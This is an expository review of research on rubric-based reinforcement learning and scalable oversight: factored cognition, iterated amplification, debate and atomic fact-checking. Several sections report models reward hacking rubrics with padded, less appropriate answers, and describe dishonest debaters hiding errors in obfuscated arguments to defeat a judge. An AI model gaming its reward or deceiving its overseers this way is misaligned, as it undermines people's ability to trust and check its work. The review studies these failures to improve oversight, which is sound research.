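A rubric score can be wrong because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric measures quality poorly. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show the effect of a poor judge in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical rubrics, with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions, using the same doctor-written rubrics.

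Both scores rose for about the first 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then fell from a peak of 31.2 percent, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, kept rising to 72 percent. The model's answers were getting worse by the same criteria GPT-4o-mini was using to score them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed rubric makes this easy. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the point for being "well-organized" on every question, whatever the summary contains. Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no trick earns points every time. Over the last third of training, leaving out half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. But this only reduced the decline. In science, the score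 still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric.

A better judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as its judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At intervals during training, they took the criteria that the judge newly credited each model with meeting, and measured the share of these credits that a panel of three leading AI models unanimously rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weaker judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one.

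They then took the medical model that had trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the untrained model on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the same three AI models preferred the *untrained* one on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

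| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this because 90.2 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 percent to things it should avoid. That imbalance is hard to prevent because a doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it could mislead or bore its reader. During training, the share of "contain" criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on the "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

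This evidence is correlational. Also, even the judges without the rubric had instructions that named the first five qualities in the table and told them to look especially hard for false claims. A judge with other priorities might not have penalized the length. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with doctor-written rubrics that give more weight to faults. The trained model's overall rating there was 4.41, compared with 4.64 for the untrained model.

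### The sum or the criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mostly to adding up the scores. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

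Training on the plain sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that question. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers could see the incentive before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the rubric score changed, in points out of 100. Naming one more item from the checklist, without discussing it, added 7.3 points. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test added 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as the score changed when they reworded an answer without changing its meaning.

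They then varied the training while keeping the same medical questions:

| What the model trained on | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum with new weights, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
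| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length alone can't explain the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, which fits the worked example.

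Having the judge read the whole checklist and then give the answer a single mark worked about as well as the most elaborate grouping. This method is close to holistic judgment, although the judge still had the list. The result weakens the hope that people can hand over the parts and keep little for themselves, because a good way to combine the criteria was to have a judge look at the whole answer again.

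None of the reward schemes in the table returned appropriateness to its starting level. Group scores still add up, so extra material still raises the reward. Training with the rewritten groups produced answers of about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 from the untrained model. But the untrained model's short, cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria, and some patients would want those details.

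Another result suggests that both explanations are partly right. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With the rewritten groups, appropriateness reached 43.1. So the rubrics had been missing an important criterion. These results somewhat overstate its benefit, though, because it overlaps heavily with the doctors' criteria that measure appropriateness.

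Grouping also makes the judge's job harder. Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly given credit. In about a third of them, a criterion had two parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. A group of criteria that count only together also has many parts, so a judge can easily make the same mistake. This may be why grouping the original criteria helped little in science, where each criterion could involve a whole derivation. It recovered about 3 points of appropriateness there, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5.

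### Trading one quality for another

A model can also raise its total score by improving in one kind of quality while getting worse in another. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided the criteria in rubrics for general chat into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. They tracked each dimension while training Qwen3-4B. The total score kept rising, but the score for communication style levelled off and the score for concision fell steadily. Few criteria covered concision and they carried little weight, so its decline had little effect on the total.

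Averaging the five dimensions equally, the obvious fix, made things worse when Xia and colleagues tried it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares whole answers, the equal average scored 64.8 and the plain sum scored 67.4. Both are mean scores over the last third of training.

Averaging scores is a problem when they vary more on some dimensions than on others. If a model's answers to one question have safety scores ranging from 0 to 1 but accuracy scores ranging only from 0.70 to 0.75, an equal average of the two will rank the answers almost entirely by safety. It worked better to measure how far each answer stood above or below the others on each dimension, in units of that dimension's typical spread, and then average those figures. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 72.5. You can therefore infer little from a weight about how much a quality counts unless you also know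 how much its scores vary.

Xia and colleagues also trained the model without a rubric, using a reward model that scores whole answers and was built from comparisons between answers. That scored 77.1, well above the rubric sum. The best result, 79.6, came from removing the part of the overall score that the rubric dimensions already explained, then combining the rest with the rubric. So the overall score contained useful information that the rubric lacked, and the rubric also added something. Arena-Hard probably favours the overall score because it also compares whole answers, and the researchers tried this only for chat.

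Training on the plain sum was still better than no training, both on Arena-Hard, where the untrained model scored 61.8, and on the study's three science and medical benchmarks.

### Where a plain sum does well

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested rubrics for science, dialogue and writing. Two AI judges from different companies compared answers from the untrained model and the model trained on the plain sum, without seeing a rubric or knowing which was which. The table gives the share of clear verdicts that favoured the untrained model:

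| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and its appropriateness score rose by 16 points. Nobody has yet explained why, but the researchers suggest that the model may have learned to work extra material into a piece instead of adding it at the end. On dialogue tasks, both judges leaned towards the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only slightly.

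In science, the judges disagreed almost completely about the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently rated the completeness as worth the extra length and GPT-5.6-luna did not, a disagreement that better checking of the criteria wouldn't settle.

The disagreement also shows how much these results depend on the choice of AI judge. The researchers measured how closely DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on the doctors' criteria matched those of physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.62, and the average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians. The model was therefore nearly as reliable as a doctor on this task, but doctors often disagree with one another. The gap was wider on complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57.

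The trained models in all four studies were small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Within that range, larger models didn't obviously do better. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the weak judge, the share of bad credits rose by about 25 percentage points in all three. Much larger models may behave differently.

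The amount of optimization against the rubric also seems to matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained one version of the model to imitate ready-made answers, each rated the best of six by a rubric, instead of training it directly on rubric scores. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, from 54.1 before training, and it did about as well on the detailed medical criteria as the model trained on rewritten groups. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this model had good answers to copy while the others had to find their own. It also got worse at some tests outside medicine. Still, picking the best of six answers gives much less room to exploit a rubric than hundreds of rounds of training do.

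The plain sum also did well on ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about research literature, scoring 62.9 against 61.1 for the rewritten groups. Some of those questions call for a list of every method researchers have tried. Each correct item is worth about the same whatever else is on the list, so adding up the items comes close to measuring the value of the whole. Medical advice is different, because a thorough list of home remedies is of little use to parents if the advice doesn't also tell them that their baby needs a doctor.

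## Can repeated splitting reduce a hard judgment to easy ones?

A rubric splits a judgment once, and the pieces can still be hard. Deciding whether a reply suits a frightened parent may take nearly as much judgment as deciding whether the reply is good. The obvious next step is to keep splitting the pieces until each is simple enough for almost anyone to judge.

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied this idea as *factored cognition*, which means breaking difficult thinking into many small tasks for people who see only their own piece. In a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each and reply immediately. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, your answer draws on about 2,500 hours of thinking, done 15 minutes at a time. Ought wanted to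 know which questions, if any, would remain unanswerable as the number of copies grew.

### Training a model to replace the team

Nobody can afford 2,500 hours per question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model to do the team's work. Their method, *iterated amplification*, is a loop:

1. A person receives a question and asks the model some subquestions that would help.
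2. The model answers them, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question.
3. Training teaches the model to give that combined answer directly.
4. The person uses the improved model to tackle harder questions in the same way.

At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model then learns to copy the simplest answers. With its help, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates a huge tree of people without anyone having to assemble one. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which keeps the human workload down.

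The loop needs no score for the final answer, because the way the person splits questions and combines results sets the standard for a good answer. The split can be clumsy, because as long as the subanswers help at all, the combined answer is better than the model's own and the model can learn from it. Because training copies only the answers, the model may learn to answer a question as a whole instead of splitting it.

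Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting steps per problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a fixed program did the splitting, and they acknowledge that the tests don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

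### A transit question, two levels down

Their worked example is a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. Shortened a little, the first two levels are:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which needs does each serve well or badly?
  - How many people will use it?
  - How fast and reliable is it?
- Which design costs more?
  - What will construction cost?
  - What will maintenance cost?
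  - What does it cost the city in other ways, such as disruption?
  - How should we weigh costs now against costs later?
- What could go wrong with each?

Suppose one design is a rail line whose plans don't specify whether trains run at night. The person assessing needs assumes they do, and reports that the line would serve night-shift hospital staff well. The person assessing maintenance assumes they don't, and reports that upkeep will be cheap because crews can work on the track from midnight to five. Both answers are reasonable, but whoever combines them will count two advantages that no version of the line can have together.

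Context was lost here both when the questions were handed out and when the answers came back. Neither person learned that the operating hours mattered to anyone else, and each short answer left out the hours it assumed. Longer answers could include such assumptions, but if every answer included all of them, the person at the top would be back to reading everything. Amplification also allows follow-up questions, so that person could ask what hours each answer assumes, but someone has to think of asking.

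Limited context also has a benefit, because people who don't know the original question can't slant their answers towards a favourite conclusion. The same applies to language models, which sometimes pick an answer for a bad reason and then write reasoning to support it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a model answer each subquestion in a separate context, without the original question. The model's written reasoning then reflected more accurately how it had reached its answer, although the final step could still ignore subanswers that didn't fit.

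Even a perfect set of subanswers would not settle which transit design is better. Christiano and colleagues note that combining the subanswers takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. They hope the model will learn to make these judgments along with everything else. Until it does, people must still make them whenever subanswers are combined.

### People with ten minutes each

Ought began by testing the idea on people. In autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles that combine mathematics and code, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player had ten minutes with the puzzle and the team's notes and code, then handed over to someone new. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players started 40 puzzles and solved four, spending 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle.

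The longest chain had 41 players. One wrong line of code survived to the end, probably because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the mistake. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required no knowledge of the puzzle. The earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to see what job would help.

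Goldhaber and Evans draw no general conclusion. The players were new to this way of working, 15 of the 40 chains had five people or fewer, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone.

Ought then turned from solving problems to judging arguments. In a trial reported in Ought (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and backed each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added opposing quotations. The judges, who never saw the review, each looked at a single step and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true, or how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. A claim passed only if every step passed.

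The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the bare claim could not tell true from false. With the full argument, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. Rejecting every claim would have been 51 percent accurate. But the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results, and other plausible rules gave 59 or 55 percent. Accuracy was 65 percent when the arguments contained only quotations and no subclaims, so the trial doesn't show that the second level of splitting helped.

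Some failures came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it clear they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation could show that.

Other steps were hard even when the judges could see the evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history, not its political statement, and the judges missed the difference. Ought concluded that many of its steps were still too complex and hoped that deeper trees would help. By 2022 it was releasing tools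 for writing programs that chain calls to language models.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried recursive splitting on a much larger task by training GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into roughly 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and usually needed two more rounds to reach a summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and chose between the model's attempts at different levels, without needing to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

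For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the best model's summaries, just over 5 percent scored 6 and just over 15 percent scored 5. Their average score was well below that of the human summaries, and many read like lists of events.

The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, as one would expect from how people judged them. Each rater compared a summary only with the text it summarized, which above the lowest level was itself a set of summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. If the summary at the next level repeats the proposal, it is faithful to its input, so a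 rater at that level cannot notice the mistake.

Each round of summarizing can also lose context. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The summary of the whole book could then miss its theme even though every lower-level summary was fair.

Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need it split into passages. But people who want to check a model's summary without reading the novel still face the problem that Wu and colleagues were trying to solve.

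### Why crowd researchers gave up on fixed workflows

People who study online piecework had been splitting tasks for years before this. They use *workflow* to mean a plan that divides a goal into small jobs and sends them to strangers on the internet. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six teams that used workflows to build websites. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when something unexpected came up. The researchers argue that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, so a plan fixed in advance will always limit it. Six teams can't prove a claim that broad, but the problem is not specific to websites.

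In slides from the same year, Bernstein (2017) proposes organising crowds like companies rather than like algorithms. Bernstein, Valentine and others built "flash organizations", temporary teams of online workers with roles and a structure that they could change. These teams took on open-ended goals such as designing a product or producing a game. A Next Big Idea Club account of the later book *Flash Teams* describes a team writing poems for a card game. The poems were beautiful but did not match, a problem that checking each poem separately would not have revealed. The team made one member "Chief Poetry Officer" for a day to turn them into a coherent set.

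*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, applies lessons from crowd work to chains of language-model calls. Its suggestions for creative tasks include collecting diverse responses, letting the user guide the process and using structures that can adapt. These bring back some of the flexibility that a fixed split removes.

### A hundred pieces, each 99 percent reliable

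Splitting also creates more chances for error. If an answer depends on 100 pieces, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. EleutherAI, a research group, saw mistakes accumulate this way when it had GPT-3 do arithmetic by splitting. The model made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper, and a single wrong step was enough to spoil the result.

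The standard repair is redundancy. Several workers answer each piece, and a vote decides. One efficient rule is to keep asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent and there is only one wrong answer to choose, then

chance that the right answer wins = *p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

| How the workers answer each piece | Chance that one piece is right | Chance that all 100 are right |
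|---|---|---|
| One try | 99% | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 97% |
| First answer to lead by three votes, independent errors | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| Any number of votes, but every voter shares half the errors | at most 99.5% | at most 61% |

The third row takes only about three times as much work as a single try, because the first three votes usually agree. In the last row, all the voters share half of the errors, and more votes can't correct those. If most voters are wrong about a piece, voting makes the result worse.

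Ought's judges had this problem. They disagreed widely, which averaging can smooth out, but they also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimates of the chance that a claim was true were mostly above 50 percent, even for false claims that the experts had made up. The best-performing rule in that trial therefore used roughly the most sceptical judge's estimate at each step instead of the average.

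### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues in late 2025, reports the most striking success of splitting so far. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a small, cheap language model for one move at a time, discarded replies that were badly formatted or unusually long, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

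At an error rate of 0.2 percent per move, a single run would have practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. By the formula, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a wrong move to about 8 in a billion and raises the chance of an error-free run to about 99 percent.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Mathematicians have known for more than a century how to divide it into moves, and the researchers gave the model the strategy. The steps are all of the same kind, so an error rate measured on a few thousand moves applies to the rest. The position of the discs contains everything the next worker needs, so splitting the task loses no context. Votes are easy to count because it is always clear whether two replies name the same move.

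Transit design has none of these features. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to split problems for language models, finds that fixed splits suit tasks with known processes. A model that has to devise the split itself may skip necessary pieces or add irrelevant ones. Meyerson and colleagues showed that a very long chain of steps can succeed when each step is reliable, but they didn't show how to obtain such steps for a task that nobody yet knows how to divide.

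### Debate: following one branch to the bottom

Even if the pieces are reliable, somebody has to judge all of them. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to judge only one piece. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which system wins. One system might claim that the rail line is cheaper and support this with figures for construction, maintenance and disruption. Its opponent disputes the maintenance figure. The first system breaks that figure into smaller claims, the opponent disputes one of those, and they continue until they reach a disagreement the person can check, such as whether a quoted contract covers night work.

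If every claim has ten subclaims and the tree is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, and the person judges one. Debate relies on the opponent to pick the right one. A false conclusion must rest on at least one false subclaim, so an honest opponent can follow the false claims down to one at the bottom. In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues explain, independent copies of the model answer the subquestions, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater with a side to defend, so the opponent's scrutiny is essential.

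The proposal includes a theorem that a judge who can only do polynomial-time checks can settle every question in *PSPACE* if two debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP, the class of questions whose yes answers the same judge can settle with a certificate from one adviser. But perfect play may require far more computing power than any real debater has.

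### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the opponent knows it must contain an error but can't find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after experiments with human debaters.

For example, two debaters might be given a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, neither of which they know. The dishonest side claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these million claims is false. The honest side can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and with known methods an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the false claim. The honest side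 therefore loses if the judge insists on seeing one wrong step.

In this example the honest side could present the quick test as a separate argument, but many questions have no such test. An experienced planner may be sure that a ridership forecast is too high without being able to say which of its thousand assumptions is wrong. The judge can't just accept the complaint that there must be an error somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about any long, sound argument.

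Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks one probability and challenges it as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

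This removes the advantage of hiding an error. The estimator can say that each of the million ranges has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Those small chances add up to enough doubt to defeat the argument, and a prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

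The key assumption is *stability*, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. If the 600-digit number really were prime, the argument from a million ranges would be valid but unstable, because a one-in-a-million doubt about each range would still undermine it. The prover would need a stable argument instead. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the questions people care about have such an argument. A transit plan with several independent reasons in its favour might, but a long chain of forecasts, each built on the last, probably would not.

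### What happens when people judge debates

Early experiments were discouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave people limited access to a text, along with arguments and counterarguments for two possible answers. The debates did not make people's answers more accurate. An earlier study with a single argument for each side had found the same.

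Akbir Khan and colleagues got a much better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models that could read a story argued over the answer to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but saw their arguments and any quotations that a program had confirmed as genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with the debate and 60 percent without it. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. The results may have been better than in the earlier studies because the debaters were stronger and the judges could trust the quotations.

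In these tests, though, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and a genuine quotation from it could settle the question. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat answering directly on tasks of this kind, but that results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate may therefore be better at giving a judge missing facts than at making hard judgments easier.

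Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on more contentious material in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease after either a debate between two AI advisers or advice from just one. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views but only about 5 for sceptics, who began with more false beliefs. The claims still had known answers, because the experiment could not have measured accuracy without them.

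A wide gap in ability between the judge and the debaters could erase these gains. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied such gaps by having language models of different strengths play oversight games against each other. They measured strength in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91 percent. When the system under oversight was 400 points stronger than its overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in the debate game and 10 percent of the time in a game about finding backdoors in code.

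### Are the pieces easier than the question?

Amplification and debate both assume that the smallest subquestions are easier to judge than the original question. This is often true of factual subquestions. It is easier to find out how much a similar railway cost than to decide whether to build a new one, and a person can check a quotation without understanding the whole book.

Value judgments behave differently. In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues further split the question of how to weigh costs now against costs later. Two of the resulting pieces, the interest rate on the city's debt and the return on other uses of the money, are questions for an economist. The third is to "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much the city cares about its future residents compared with its present ones. That piece is shorter than the original question but no easier, and the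 person who receives it no longer has the context of the railway, which might have helped them answer it.

Judgments about evidence can be just as hard to reduce to easy ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting the question of whether a new AI system is safe, and one of the pieces is how relevant a particular experiment is to that question. Experts may disagree about the experiment's relevance as much as they do about the system's safety. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing methods can recombine such answers when their errors are related. They consider it an open question how often the pieces of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole.

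They also suggest that researchers could test this by taking questions that specialists can judge reliably and laypeople can't, giving the laypeople different ways of splitting them, and measuring how close they get to the specialists' answers. For a transit plan, that might mean asking residents to judge a ridership forecast piece by piece and comparing their verdict with that of experienced forecasters. If the residents did no better with the pieces than with the whole forecast, splitting it further would only create more chances for error.

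## Can an explanation be checked fact by fact?

AI researchers routinely break the judgment of whether a text is accurate into smaller checks. Comparing one statement with a source is easier than judging a whole page, so they use programs that split the page into statements, check each one and count how many are true. But an explanation also has to make its reader understand something, and it can fail at that even if every statement in it is true.

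### Cutting a text into atomic claims

The method is called *decompose-then-verify*. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced its best-known version, FActScore, in 2023 to measure the accuracy of biographies that language models had written. One model breaks the biography into *atomic claims*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A search program then finds relevant passages in a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support each claim:

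score = supported claims ÷ all claims

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about the actor Liam Neeson, who supposedly first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for a starring role in Steven Spielberg's film *Schindler's List*. The sentence splits into six claims. Five cover the date, the starring role, the film's name, the fact that it is a film, and its director, and the sixth combines the role with the date. If the date were wrong, two of the six claims would fail and the sentence would score 67 percent. Without the sixth claim, the same mistake would leave a score of 80 percent.

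The method shows a reader exactly which claims failed, and it now works well for some kinds of text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a claim's conditions attached to it but checks them separately. For a sentence giving France's population in 2026 without its overseas departments, the program checks the figure, the year and the exclusion. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, its scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.91 with scores based on human checking and typically differed from them by about eight percentage points. Biographies suit the method because they consist mostly of separate facts about one person.

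Claims about arithmetic suit it even better. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that tests financial claims against companies' filed data. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing methods accepted between 6 and 92.

The score depends on the method, though, even if the text doesn't change. Wanner and colleagues tried several ways of splitting and checking the same biographies, which 12 language models had written. FActScore's approach gave an average score of 33 percent. Adding context to each claim before checking it, for example by replacing "he" with the person's name, raised the average to 46 percent, and another combination of methods gave 62 percent.

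Smaller claims aren't always easier to check either. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that different verifiers are most confident with claims of different sizes, and that one was most confident with claims containing two facts. They trained a program to decide when to stop splitting, which raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. In tests on short claims with the evidence supplied, Liu and colleagues got their best overall results without splitting the claims.

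### Four true sentences and a false cause

Suppose these events happened in a small town, in this order:

1. A supermarket opened outside the town.
2. Shops on Mill Street lost customers.
3. Three shops on Mill Street closed.
4. The council moved the number 7 bus away from Mill Street.

A local newsletter prints the same four sentences in a different order, starting with the last one and ending with the supermarket. Its readers will conclude that the council ruined the shops by moving the bus, and that a supermarket then came to replace them. Every sentence is still true, so a program that checks them one at a time scores both versions at 100 percent.

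Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 cases like this. A language model listed the events in accurate summaries of books and television episodes, and a program shuffled each list. The model then wrote a new account one event at a time, having been told to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. In the easiest cases, 80 to 90 percent of event pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5 to 15 percent were. Two people checked 200 of these false accounts and found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the overall meaning.

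Zheng and colleagues then asked a range of automatic evaluators to score the true and false accounts against the original text. In the table, 100 means that an evaluator always rates a true account above a false one, and 50 is what guessing would achieve:

| Evaluator | What it compares with the source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One atomic claim at a time | 50.5 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 54.7 |
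| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | The whole account at once | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole account at once | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Atomic claims and the order of events | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. It used GPT-4o-mini to check the claims, and the same model did about 14 points better when it read the whole account than when it checked separate claims. These models are old, and current ones would probably catch more of the lies by reading the whole text. A better model would help FActScore much less, because a list of separate claims doesn't show the order of events unless the claims mention dates.

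The researchers tried to fix this with DoveScore. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on time, checks them all, and compares the order of the events with their order in the source. It then multiplies the share of events that are correct by a score for their order, so getting more events right can't make up for a scrambled story. This is the same remedy as grouping a rubric's criteria so that they count only together. DoveScore did much better than FActScore, but on the hardest cases it scored 57.9, slightly below the 59.2 that Qwen3-32B achieved by reading the whole account.

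### Does splitting preserve truth?

A checker that works claim by claim needs assurance that the whole is true when all its parts are. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no accepted criterion under which splitting a claim into atomic claims preserves its truth. They searched by following citations, so they may have missed one, and they don't argue that a criterion is impossible. They also found guarantees only for individual components of fact-checking systems, but no framework that combines them into a guarantee about the published verdict.

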